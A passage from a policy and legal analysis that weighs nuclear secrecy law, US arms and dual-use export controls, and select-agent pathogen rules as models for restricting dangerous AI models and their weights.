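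A secrecy order is an attractive model for AI because it restricts one invention and leaves the rest of the field alone. But the system depends on inventors applying for patents. Someone who fears an order can keep the invention as a trade secret instead, much as an AI developer might skip a test. Nuclear law closes that gap by requiring anyone who makes a useful atomic invention to report it within six months if they don't seek a patent.

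### Whether a model can be born secret

Congress could list nuclear subjects in 1946 because hardly anyone outside the weapons programme worked on them. But reactors can make weapons material as well as electricity, so reactor data was also secret from creation, which soon held back civilian industry. V. Lawrence Parsegian, an engineering professor, told Congress in 1957 that only the favoured few with access could be expected to have new ideas about reactors. A panel had already recommended limiting the doctrine to weapons.

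An AI rule would be harder to define. The category it makes secret would have to be something like "models that give serious help with cyberattacks", and only testing can show which models those are. A broader category, such as all large language models, would also cover translation and tax advice. The existing doctrine can't be used instead, because it covers only nuclear information, not computer security or biology.

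The born-secret doctrine could still apply to a model that contains too much information about nuclear weapons. *AI “Born Secret”?*, by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, distinguishes a model that outputs Restricted Data from one that is itself secret. An answer containing workable bomb instructions may communicate Restricted Data, even if the model pieced it together from public sources as Morland did. Perhaps only the answers are secret if the developer keeps the weights and can filter such answers out, but if the developer publishes the weights and anyone can extract the information, the weights themselves may have been secret since training.

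This distinction is sensible, but it makes the doctrine much less automatic. Someone still has to run an evaluation, because whether anyone can retrieve the information depends on elicitation. The developer can't easily grade the answers, because people without a clearance may not know which are correct and still secret. Zhang and Henderson therefore want the government to publish thresholds and give smaller developers, who lack contacts in the agencies, a clear way to get their models checked.

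They also suggest that a developer's public warnings about nuclear risk could help prove that it had reason to believe its model's output would injure the United States. That argument seems weak, because a developer can warn that future models may be dangerous without knowing anything about a particular answer. It would also penalise the companies that look for the danger and report it.

### Free speech and the need for a statute

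The constitutional challenges to a born-secret law for AI would depend on what the law restricted. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, because weights are instructions to a machine and people don't read or debate them. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. On their reading, a federal appeals court declined to protect object code in an encryption case. The First Amendment probably does protect training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them in a form that other people can read. It probably also protects text that a person uses a model to produce. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of this.

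Classifying research would be the hardest to defend. An order not to publish is a prior restraint, which American courts presume unconstitutional, and the government would have to meet the standard from the Pentagon Papers case. In 2025 Mark and Scher thought the government lacked hard evidence of what AI could destroy. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy have since strengthened the evidence. But a paper on a training method would rarely cause immediate harm, because someone must still gather the data and computing power, train the model and use it in an attack.

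Requiring approval before release would have a better chance in court. Mark and Scher say that courts accept licensing of speech if the standards are clear, the decision is prompt, a judge can review it and the government has to justify a refusal. The June 2026 order would have done badly on this test if a court had treated it as a restriction on speech. It had no published criteria, and the presumption of denial meant Anthropic had to justify a licence.

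Officials also need authority from Congress, which must give an agency an intelligible principle to follow when delegating power to it. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Since a 2024 ruling, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of its statute. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing law lets an agency classify AI research or broadly restrict the release of models. They consider the Defense Production Act a poor substitute because Congress wrote it to secure supplies rather than to keep products off the market.

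The failure of Part 26 supports their conclusion. In 1965, Barrett raised an early form of the major questions argument against an agency whose statute already covered "all data" on named subjects. An agency trying to classify AI research under a general law on emerging technology would have a much weaker case.

### The case for a narrow rule

The government's lawyers gave the best reason for secrecy from creation in a footnote to their *Progressive* brief. Such secrecy keeps sensitive information from getting out before officials can assess it. This reason is stronger for model weights than for an article, because testing can take weeks, thieves may steal the weights in the meantime, and a developer that publishes weights can never recall them.

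Congress could therefore make the weights of the largest new models, identified by a compute threshold, confidential from the end of training until testing is complete. During that time, the developer could not publish the weights or send them abroad, and other rules would govern hosted access. The restriction should also expire after a fixed number of weeks. Restricted Data would have expired in a similar way, after three years, under the clause that Congress dropped in 1954.

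Such a rule should follow the timing of the nuclear system but not its personnel rules. Access to Restricted Data normally requires a background investigation, and a similar requirement would shut out many of the foreign engineers who work on the models. The rule would mainly burden open-weight developers, by delaying their releases some weeks. An objection that is harder to answer is that the rule would not bind developers in China, who publish the strongest open weights. It would therefore do the most good for American models well ahead of the Chinese ones and little for those that only match them.

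For research the case is much weaker, though secrecy has sometimes worked. In 1940 American physicists agreed to hold back papers that might help Germany. One of these papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But the missing papers also alerted a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov. In 1942 he noticed that leading physicists no longer appeared in American journals, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

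The physicists had judged one result at a time and needed no statute. AI developers can withhold a dangerous method in the same way without raising a First Amendment question. A born-secret law would have to either describe the method before anyone had discovered it or cover so much research that it also restricted defensive work.

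## Case-by-case rulings under arms export law

Under arms export law, officials usually start with an existing item, such as a thermal camera or an encryption program, and decide which restrictions fit it. Nuclear secrecy, by contrast, covers discoveries in a subject before anyone has made them. An AI rule that responds to tests on a finished model would work much like arms export law.

### Two lists and two departments

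The State Department keeps the US Munitions List under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The list has 21 categories of weapons, military equipment and related technical data. The Commerce Department, through BIS, keeps the Commerce Control List under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). This list covers dual-use goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. Most ordinary products have no entry on either list. Lawyers call them "EAR99", and a company can send them to most foreign customers without a licence.

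The list a product is on affects how freely a company can export it. ITAR requires approval for nearly every foreign person, including citizens of close allies, and a foreign manufacturer that builds a listed American part into its own product needs US approval to sell that product on. The Commerce list is more selective about destinations. Some entries require a licence for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, while others apply only to exports to Pakistan or Iraq, according to *Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

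ITAR also controls "defence services", which include helping a foreign person use a defence article. If a model were on the Munitions List, running it for foreign customers might count as such a service. Officials would then avoid the weakest point in the June order, because they would not have to show that anything had left the company's servers.

### How officials rule on one item

When it is unclear which list applies, the State Department settles the matter with a commodity jurisdiction determination. Any person may request one, according to the State Department's *Request for Commodity Jurisdiction Determination Form* (2026). The procedure in eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests* has four steps:

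1. The applicant files Form DS-4076 electronically, with specifications, brochures and a history of the product's design, development and use. The applicant does not have to register as an arms maker first.
2. The State Department notifies and consults the Defense and Commerce Departments, and other agencies and industry where appropriate.
3. The applicant gets a preliminary response within 10 working days. If there is no final ruling after 45 days, the applicant may ask for faster treatment, but the regulation sets no final deadline.
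4. An applicant who disagrees can ask a deputy assistant secretary of state to reconsider, which takes up to 30 days, and can then appeal to the assistant secretary for political-military affairs.

The State Department decides both appeals. The Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing the designation of an item as a defence article, although an exporter can argue that the restriction is unconstitutional. The ruling only identifies which department issues the licences. It does not approve any export, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a Commodity Jurisdiction request*.

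Under eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, an item belongs on the Munitions List if it meets the criteria of an existing entry or provides "equivalent performance capabilities" to a listed item. Officials judge this from the item's form and fit, its function and performance, and the history the applicant supplied. They can also add a new kind of item if it provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage". Such an item stays in Category XXI until the department writes a proper entry for it. For Category XXI, officials consider an item's function and performance and how other countries control similar items.

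The buyer's intended use, military or civilian, does not by itself decide whether an item belongs on the list, so a developer could not keep a model off it just by showing that its customers were banks and hospitals.

### What a test result could prove

These criteria don't exclude evaluation results, and "function and performance capability" fairly describes what an evaluation measures. But the applicant would have to specify the article, such as the weights or a hosted product, because a test with safeguards off is good evidence about the weights, but a ruling on a hosted product should take the safeguards into account. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could in principle get different rulings even though they share one underlying model.

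Equivalent performance would be difficult to prove. Officials would have to find a listed item that does the same work as the model and compare the two. In their published results, AISI and CAISI compare models with one another or with human experts, not with the tools that military hackers use. The Defense Department could presumably run such a comparison, but it would probably classify the results.

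A critical advantage is even harder to establish, because it depends on what other countries already have. GPT-6.2 Astra completely solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence of performance. But that result doesn't establish how much a foreign intelligence service would gain from the model, since the service may already have skilled hackers or an open-weight model nearly as good. Somebody with access to intelligence has to assess that gain.

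The product's history would usually help the developer keep a general-purpose model off the Munitions List, because such a model was designed for civilian use. The "form and fit" criteria suit physical parts such as missile fins and have no meaning for a file of model weights. A version that a company had trained specifically for military hacking would be a much stronger candidate for the list.

Rulings also take time. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. If the company had requested a jurisdiction ruling that day, it could not have asked officials to speed it up until mid-October. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Because a ruling covers a particular article, the new model would have needed its own request unless the department had written a general entry by then.

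### Encryption and the book on a disk

Until 1996 most strong encryption was on the Munitions List, and two people who asked for jurisdiction rulings sued over the results. One of them, an engineer named Phil Karn, asked in 1994 about *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that includes printed encryption programs. The State Department ruled that the book was not subject to its export controls, but that a floppy disk holding the same programs was a defence article. A federal judge dismissed Karn's suit in 1996, holding that the statute barred review of the designation and rejecting his free speech claim.

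Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had more success in court. He wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, which the State Department had ruled a munition. A federal judge in California held in 1996 that source code is speech, and later that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. An appeal panel agreed in 1999. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

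The department could defend treating Karn's disk differently from his book, because a computer can run the code on the disk at once, while someone has to type in the code from the book. But the typing would take only an afternoon. Model weights raise less of this difficulty, because printing and retyping a trillion numbers is impractical. A developer would also find it much harder than Bernstein did to argue that its file is something people read.

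On 15 November 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce list by memorandum, after deciding that Commerce controls could adequately protect national security (Clinton, 1996, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). Products designed for military use stayed on the Munitions List.

Encryption exports remained controlled after the change of list. Commerce's interim rule, printed in the Federal Register (1996) that December, imposed new controls on combined national security and foreign policy grounds. Clinton told Congress in a letter that the Justice Department would now have a say on encryption licences. *Executive Order 13026* (1996) let Commerce consider whether foreign companies sold comparable products, but did not require it to lift a control if they did. The plan behind the move also envisaged a worldwide system for managing encryption keys,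 and exporters who wanted easier terms had to commit to products that let the authorities recover the keys. Most of the real relaxation came in 2000.

A developer whose model moved from a severe legal category to a milder one could be similarly disappointed. The new category matters less than its licence terms, which can preserve nearly everything the old category required.

### Commercial satellites

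In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed just after launch. Engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American satellite maker, helped Chinese investigators explain this and earlier failures. Members of Congress feared that the advice could also improve Chinese missiles, and a law enacted in October 1998 moved commercial satellites from the Commerce list to the Munitions List, effective March 1999. A House committee that was still investigating when the law passed concluded in December 1998 that the fear was justified.

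Industry figures show the American share of world satellite-making revenue falling from roughly three-fifths in the late 1990s to roughly two-fifths by the middle of the next decade. Critics of the control attributed the drop to ITAR, but it is weaker evidence for that than it seems. The telecommunications boom ended soon after the law took effect, European manufacturers were merging into stronger companies, and satellite makers win so few large orders each year that a handful of contracts can change market shares by several points.

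Better evidence is that European companies began to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites, which contained no listed American parts and could therefore be launched on Chinese rockets. A slump in demand would not have given them a reason to avoid American parts, so the export control must have caused at least some of the loss, though how much is unknown.

Because Congress had made the change by statute, officials could not reverse it. Congress returned that power to the president in January 2013, and most commercial satellites moved back to the Commerce list in 2014, 15 years after they had left it. The move did not reopen the Chinese market, because the regional stability regulation still sets a policy of denying licences for spacecraft items going to China.

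An AI company could lose customers faster than the satellite makers did. Designing an American component out of a satellite takes years, while a business that buys hosted access to a model can often switch within days, and a Chinese open-weight model may meet its needs. The satellite case is also a warning against writing a particular item's status into a statute. Even when officials can make the change alone, eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction* requires them to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an item from the Munitions List, but requires no comparable notice before they add one.

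### A temporary control on imagery software

In January 2020 BIS imposed what Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020) called the first dual-use export control explicitly aimed at a kind of AI software. It covered programs for training a neural network to recognise objects, such as vehicles or houses, in geospatial imagery. It applied only to software with four listed features, including a graphical interface for picking out examples and a step that evened out differences in scale, colour and rotation.

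BIS used a temporary category, 0Y521, where Y is replaced by a letter for the type of item, such as D for software. It is the Commerce list's equivalent of Category XXI. Commerce can put an item there if the Defense and State Departments agree that it provides "at least a significant military or intelligence advantage", a lower standard than the "critical" advantage in ITAR, or for foreign policy reasons. The entry can take effect the day BIS publishes it, without prior public comment.

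An 0Y521 entry lasts one year. If BIS has not moved the item to a permanent entry by then, the item becomes EAR99. BIS can extend the entry for a second and a third year if the government has proposed the same control to the relevant international group. BIS can extend it beyond three years only if the under secretary who heads the bureau determines that national security or foreign policy requires it and publishes the decision.

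The international group for the imagery software was the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which some 40 countries coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use items. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) reports that the United States submitted its proposal in time, but the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and held only limited discussions in 2021. BIS extended the control twice, the second time until 6 January 2023. A June 2026 copy of the 0Y521 table, in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, still has that date and no renewal, so the software has apparently been EAR99 since then. The table's only other item, an epoxy that hides components from X-ray imaging, has an end date in November 2016.

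The control on the imagery software expired while the Wassenaar members were not talking, and apparently nobody had found that the software had become harmless. The expiry date still served its purpose, because someone in government had to make a case for continuing the restriction. Secrecy orders on inventions had no such limit, and agencies renewed them for decades.

Akin Gump's lawyers noted that BIS had not defined "geospatial" and wondered whether the term might cover car sensors, rooftop security cameras or a panoramic phone video with location data. The deemed-export rule also applied to the source code, so a foreign engineer on a work visa, unless Canadian, would have needed a licence to receive it, even if that engineer had written it.

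### The rise and repeal of the control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also tried a permanent entry for model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091 for closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country. According to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), the entry came with its own foreign direct product rule, which extends American control to things made abroad with American technology. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted deemed exports to the permanent employees of companies based in a list of approved countries, whereas the June 2026 order at first covered all of Anthropic's foreign employees.

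Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the GAO. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, and Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that officials had been told not to enforce it. The announcement alone did not repeal the regulation, and the law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the GAO to determine whether the press release was itself a rule. BIS sent a partial rescission to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

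The regulation was therefore still in the federal code on 8 June 2026, four days before the order against Anthropic. The government had promised not to use this published control on weights, and it instead restricted two models by letter on grounds that nobody had tested. Entry 4E091 would not have given officials what they wanted, because it covered weights and not customers' access. It also would have applied only if the models had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Anthropic's public statements do not establish whether they did.

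On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the diffusion regulations in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), stating that they had "never been enforced". The new rule removes the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, several licence exceptions and entry 4E091, which covered model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. BIS did not replace the entry for weights. A company that wants to send a leading model's weights to a data centre in most countries now needs a licence only if the recipient or intended use is restricted, or if BIS has sent the company a letter requiring one.

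Another part of the November rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in third countries. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so it required a licence to export the chips instead. An exporter needs one if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. An AI rule could treat weights the same way, requiring a licence to send them to a foreign data centre and setting conditions on whom that centre may serve. Such a rule would not cover models that run on servers in the United States.

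### A temporary entry for models

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put AI models in the 0Y521 category once it has identified the technical parameters that concern it, so that all developers know which models are covered. This would be clearly better than sending a letter to one company.

| | Jurisdiction ruling (ITAR) | 0Y521 entry (EAR) | Is-informed letter (EAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | State, after consulting Defense and Commerce | Commerce, if Defense and State agree | Commerce alone |
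| Whom it binds | Whoever makes or exports that article | Every exporter of an item that fits the description | The company that receives it |
| Expiry | None | One year, normally three at most | None unless officials set one |

Officials would also review licence applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that came with the June order.

The hard part of writing an 0Y521 entry is describing the item it covers. BIS can identify the item by model number or in broader terms, so an entry could name a single AI model. That would be quick, but it would single out a company, much as a letter does, and would not cover the next release. A broader entry might cover the weights of any model that, with its safeguards off, completes a named cyber range in at least half its runs for less than $500 a run. Both OpenAI models that solved Zero Energy would have met that test. But a developer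 would have to run the range, or get somebody else to run it, to know whether its model was covered, and one that preferred not to know could delay the test. The test would also need replacing within months, which is at least compatible with an entry that expires after a year.

Publishing the parameters would conflict with current US policy, because the cyber threshold for a "covered frontier model" under Executive Order 14409 is classified. Officials could publish a rougher test and keep the classified one for borderline cases. Renewal raises a similar disclosure problem. To extend the entry beyond one year, the United States would have to propose the control to an international group, probably Wassenaar, which decides by consensus and includes Russia. The proposal would only have to be submitted, not adopted, but American officials might be reluctant to tell Russian diplomats which abilities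 they fear most.

An entry would also not settle what it means to export a model. Mayer Brown notes that even the diffusion rule, which controlled weights, never addressed whether a model is "technology" in the legal sense. (The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but the word plainly did not refer to AI models.) An entry that covered weights would have a firm legal basis, but one that claimed to cover foreign customers' use of a hosted service would face the same dispute as the June order.

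One of those customers, Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in June to overturn the order. It argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority.

### When an answer is technical data

Officials could also control a model's output instead of the model itself, since ITAR defines technical data by its content. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four developers, and all of them produced information that was probably controlled. The tests relied on a specialist who used to analyse jurisdiction requests for the State Department, which makes the finding more credible than a layman's reading of the list, although it is still one expert's judgement.

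Both ITAR and the EAR exclude public information, which could exempt models that learn from public text. Just Security gives three reasons why these exclusions may not apply. First, a model can combine scattered facts into something that no source contained. Second, the ITAR exclusion covers only certain channels, such as bookshops, libraries and university research that is ordinarily published, so material from an ordinary website may not qualify. Third, giving an answer to one user does not publish it.

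The point about combining scattered facts is the strongest, and Judge Warren accepted much the same argument about Morland's hydrogen bomb article. The claim that an answer is not a publication seems weaker. If anyone can ask the same question and get much the same answer, the information is arguably already generally available. Neither department has issued guidance. ITAR also excludes general scientific and engineering principles of the kind taught in schools, so many answers fall outside it.

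If an answer is controlled, someone other than the foreign user must be the exporter, since the user is the recipient. Just Security concludes that for a closed model the exporter is the company that developed and runs the model, because the company decides which filters to use and who gets access. This is reasonable but awkward for a company that can't verify its users' nationality. The same answer may be allowed for a Canadian in Canada, require a licence for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia.

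Giving controlled answers does not make a model a defence article, just as being able to draw a missile fin does not make an engineer one. If an evaluation finds that a model gives out controlled designs, the sensible response is to filter those answers, and to restrict the weights only if they are about to go somewhere the filters won't apply. The Munitions List fits cyber abilities especially poorly because it consists mainly of military hardware. The Commerce list has entries for software specially designed to create or deliver "intrusion software" and for the technology to develop it, with exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. A working exploit that a model writes for a foreign customer may come closer to those entries than to anything in ITAR.

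The developer's own staff are the most likely to see controlled answers, because they use models before the safeguards are in place. Just Security recommends covering them with technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. Under such a plan, a company logs queries to its internal models, screens the staff who use them and limits access to the system. The same precaution should apply to evaluations. A tester who switches off the safeguards and asks for weapons designs may obtain controlled data, and if that tester is a foreign national, the test could be an unlicensed export. A rule that relies on outside testing, including testing by British officials, should give testers a clear exemption.

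### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry expects most AI technology to stay freely exportable. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the ministry issues a final list.

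Chinese officials thus chose nearly the opposite of the June order. They publicly named kinds of technology before restricting them, whereas the Commerce Department named two products in a letter. The American order also cut off hosted access, but a Chinese company can still sell foreigners access to models hosted in China. It needs permission only to send a restricted model abroad, which is close to the long-standing American view of what counts as an export.

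The draft does little to prevent misuse, although the ministry gives this as one of its aims. A criminal abroad who wants help with an attack can still use the website. The exemption for published technology is harder to criticise because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Together, the exclusions suggest that Beijing mainly wants to keep valuable technology from leaving the country, and that preventing dangerous use comes second.

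China's draft list could still affect an American ruling. When State Department officials consider an item for Category XXI, they must consider how other nations control similar items. If the list becomes final, they can cite a major power that restricts the transfer of models, but not one that restricts foreigners from using them.

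## Listing dangerous pathogens and toxins

Export law mostly applies when an item leaves the country or reaches a foreigner. American law also regulates who may hold some dangerous pathogens and toxins within the country. The select agent programme lists these agents, and anyone who holds one must register, submit staff to background checks and meet security rules. Virologists also work under rules that apply when an experiment gives a dangerous result, a closer parallel to an evaluation that finds a dangerous ability in a model.

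### Why the rules cover possession

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and links to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a collection that supplies laboratories. No law prohibited him from having them. Morse (2015) reports in *Pathogen Security* that police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of Harris's car, and that he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud.

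Congress responded in 1996 with a law requiring laboratories to register if they sent or received a listed agent. A laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any did not have to register. After someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001, killing five people, the FBI asked for a list of every laboratory with the bacterium, and the list it got was probably incomplete. A 2002 law therefore extended registration to possession and use. An export control on model weights has the same gap as the 1996 law, because it gives officials no record of who holds copies within the country.

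### What goes on the list

Under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* (42 U.S.C. 262a), the health secretary must list every agent and toxin with "the potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety". The secretary has to consider:

- how exposure affects human health;
- how contagious the agent is and how it reaches people;
- whether drugs and vaccines against it exist and work.

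The secretary may add other criteria and must consult other departments and scientific experts. The statute sets no minimum score for listing an agent. Because of the third criterion, a good new vaccine can weaken the case for listing a germ even if the germ hasn't changed. The Agriculture Department keeps a parallel list for threats to animals and plants and gives economic damage much more weight.

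The first list, in 1997, had 42 agents and toxins, which officials and outside experts chose from an international export control list. By 2015 there were 65. Most entries are just names, such as Ebola virus or ricin, but the entry for Newcastle disease virus, which infects poultry, depends on test results. According to Morse, a strain counts as virulent if it scores at least 0.7 on a standard index of how badly it harms day-old chicks, or if one site in its proteins has a sequence typical of virulent strains. The entry includes a warning that failing to find that sequence does not prove a strain is harmless.

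Fragments of genetic material are harder to list. Synthetic genetic material from a listed virus falls under the rules if it can produce infectious virus. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 law article, criticises the programme for covering whole genomes but not shorter sequences of concern.

### What a holder must do

A laboratory must show a lawful purpose to register. It may give access only to people with a legitimate need, and the government checks each of them at least every five years. According to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, the laboratory requests access for a named person, who completes a form and two fingerprint cards for an FBI unit to review.

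The law bars people convicted of serious crimes, fugitives, unlawful drug users and several other groups. It also bars nationals of countries the State Department says support terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. Other foreigners can work with the agents once they pass the check. Someone who is refused access can ask the health secretary to review the decision and then go to court, although the judge may consider evidence that the person never sees.

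Registered laboratories must also get approval for transfers, report thefts, losses and releases, and admit inspectors. Violations can bring civil fines of up to $250,000 for an individual or $500,000 for an organisation. At the end of 2012 the programme covered more than 400 facilities and about 13,000 approved people.

The statute exempts a diagnostic laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample if the laboratory reports the finding and then transfers or destroys the sample as the rules require. The secretary can also grant a 30-day exemption to someone helping with a public health emergency, and extend it once by another 30 days.

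### The stricter tier

At first the same controls applied to every agent on the list, although some were far more dangerous than others. In 2009 a federal advisory board recommended that officials shorten the list or divide it by risk. President Obama ordered the division in 2010, and a federal panel chose 13 agents for the stricter Tier 1. They pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and have the greatest potential for mass casualties or devastating effects on the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. They include smallpox, Ebola, anthrax and foot-and-mouth disease, which would mainly harm farming.

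Tier 1 laboratories need three physical barriers around the agent, an intrusion alarm, a known response time for guards or police, and screening of visitors and their vehicles. They must also assess staff before giving them access and keep assessing them afterwards. Locks and alarms do little to stop a scientist who has a key, and officials added the staff assessments partly because investigators had concluded that the 2001 anthrax spores presumably came from a federal laboratory.

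### How agents enter and leave

Officials must review and republish the list every two years, but a single change can take much longer. The most recent removals took effect on 16 January 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024). They were three species of *Brucella* bacteria, African horse sickness virus and a plant pathogen. The health department had issued an advance notice in 2020 and a formal proposal in January 2024, so the process took at least four years. In its final rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Agriculture Department says it started its review within two years of finishing the previous one, and on that reading the two-year requirement sets no deadline for finishing a review.

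The Agriculture Department's inspection service, APHIS (2024), expected that removing the *Brucella* bacteria from the list would speed up research on vaccines and diagnostic tests, even though the bacteria were still harmful. Regulators can thus remove an agent because the restrictions impede research that would protect people and animals from it. Reviews can also make the rules stricter. The January 2024 proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have moved Nipah virus up to Tier 1.

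Officials can add an agent much faster. On 17 November 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a rule, effective the same day, that added certain chimeric viruses, which combine genetic material from different viruses (CDC, 2021). The entry covers any virus made by deliberately adding genes for the virulence factors of SARS-CoV, the cause of the 2003 SARS outbreak, to SARS-CoV-2, the cause of COVID-19. Holders had a month to notify the programme and three months to register, and the public could comment until 18 January 2022. Making such a virus also became a restricted experiment that needs the CDC's prior approval, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *What's New* (2021).

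Slides from the CDC (2022) show that by the following May the agency had received three comments, and no laboratory had asked to add the viruses to its registration. The CDC made the rule final in 2023 without changing it (Ballotpedia, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins rule (2023)*). Acting before taking comments did little damage here because apparently nobody had to stop using anything, whereas Anthropic's customers did in June 2026.

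A laboratory can also get a weakened strain of a listed agent excluded. For the chimeric viruses, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Regulation of SARS‑CoV/SARS‑CoV-2 Chimeric Viruses* calls for a documented history of not causing disease in people or relevant animals, defined mutations known to weaken the virus, and data showing those mutations seldom revert. The last requirement is the most demanding because a weakened strain may regain its virulence as it multiplies.

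### When an experiment gives a dangerous result

A virus that nobody has made yet is hard to list by name, so research funders have put conditions on experiments. The best-documented example is a 2014 grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research organisation. The grant paid for work on bat coronaviruses, some of it at the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

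In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals by the respiratory route. NIH officials asked EcoHealth in 2016 whether its plan to make chimeric coronaviruses fell under the pause. EcoHealth thought it highly unlikely that the viruses would be dangerous, but promised to stop work and tell NIH immediately if any of them grew much better than expected. NIH let the work proceed on that condition. By 2018 the threshold was growth more than one log (a factor of ten) above that of the natural strains.

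In work from the 2018–19 grant year, mice with a human receptor became sicker from a chimeric virus than from the original bat virus. EcoHealth did not report this unexpected result right away, although the grant required it to, according to a letter to Congress from NIH (2021). The same letter says the viruses were too genetically distant from SARS-CoV-2 to have led to the pandemic.

EcoHealth disputes both the result and the delay in its reply to *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). EcoHealth says that virologists usually measure growth by titre, the concentration of infectious virus, while this experiment counted copies of the viral genome, including those from dead and incomplete viruses. Nobody measured titres. EcoHealth adds that the difference had disappeared by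 the end of the experiment and that there were few mice.

EcoHealth says it had already described the same experiment in its April 2018 progress report and discussed that report with NIH on a call in July. NIH could not determine whether the two reports described the same experiment. EcoHealth's next report was due in September 2019 and arrived in August 2021. EcoHealth says NIH's online system had locked it out, but the auditors found no evidence of this. An NIH witness, quoted by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic (2024), testified that three wrong passwords had blocked one login method and that EcoHealth used another the same day.

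NIH had its own failings. The auditors agreed that mentioning a result in a progress report is not immediate notification, but found that NIH had never clearly defined how and when EcoHealth should notify it. NIH's rules required it to follow up on the overdue report within 30 days, but it took almost two years. The auditors did not assess the science, which would require the original data. The Wuhan institute had not supplied the laboratory notebooks, which NIH requested in November 2021 and again in a January letter (NIH, 2022).

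EcoHealth's point about genome copies is reasonable and might have persuaded NIH that the viruses were no more dangerous than expected. But it is a poor reason for not calling NIH, because the condition existed so that officials could examine this kind of doubtful result. The dispute also shows that the condition should have specified which measure of growth counted, at what point in the experiment, how many hours EcoHealth had to report, and who could see the raw data. A rule for AI developers would need the same kinds of details. "Report a large increase in cyber ability at once" would lead to the same argument, but about token budgets and safeguard settings instead of genome copies and titres.

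### The current policy on dangerous experiments

The government's rules for such experiments have changed several times since then. A 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

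It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and that could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making the agent more harmful or easier to transmit, helping it resist drugs or evade immunity, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. Work that only might have such an outcome can still be funded if an independent panel concludes it does not meet the definition. The panel should normally decide within 90 days.

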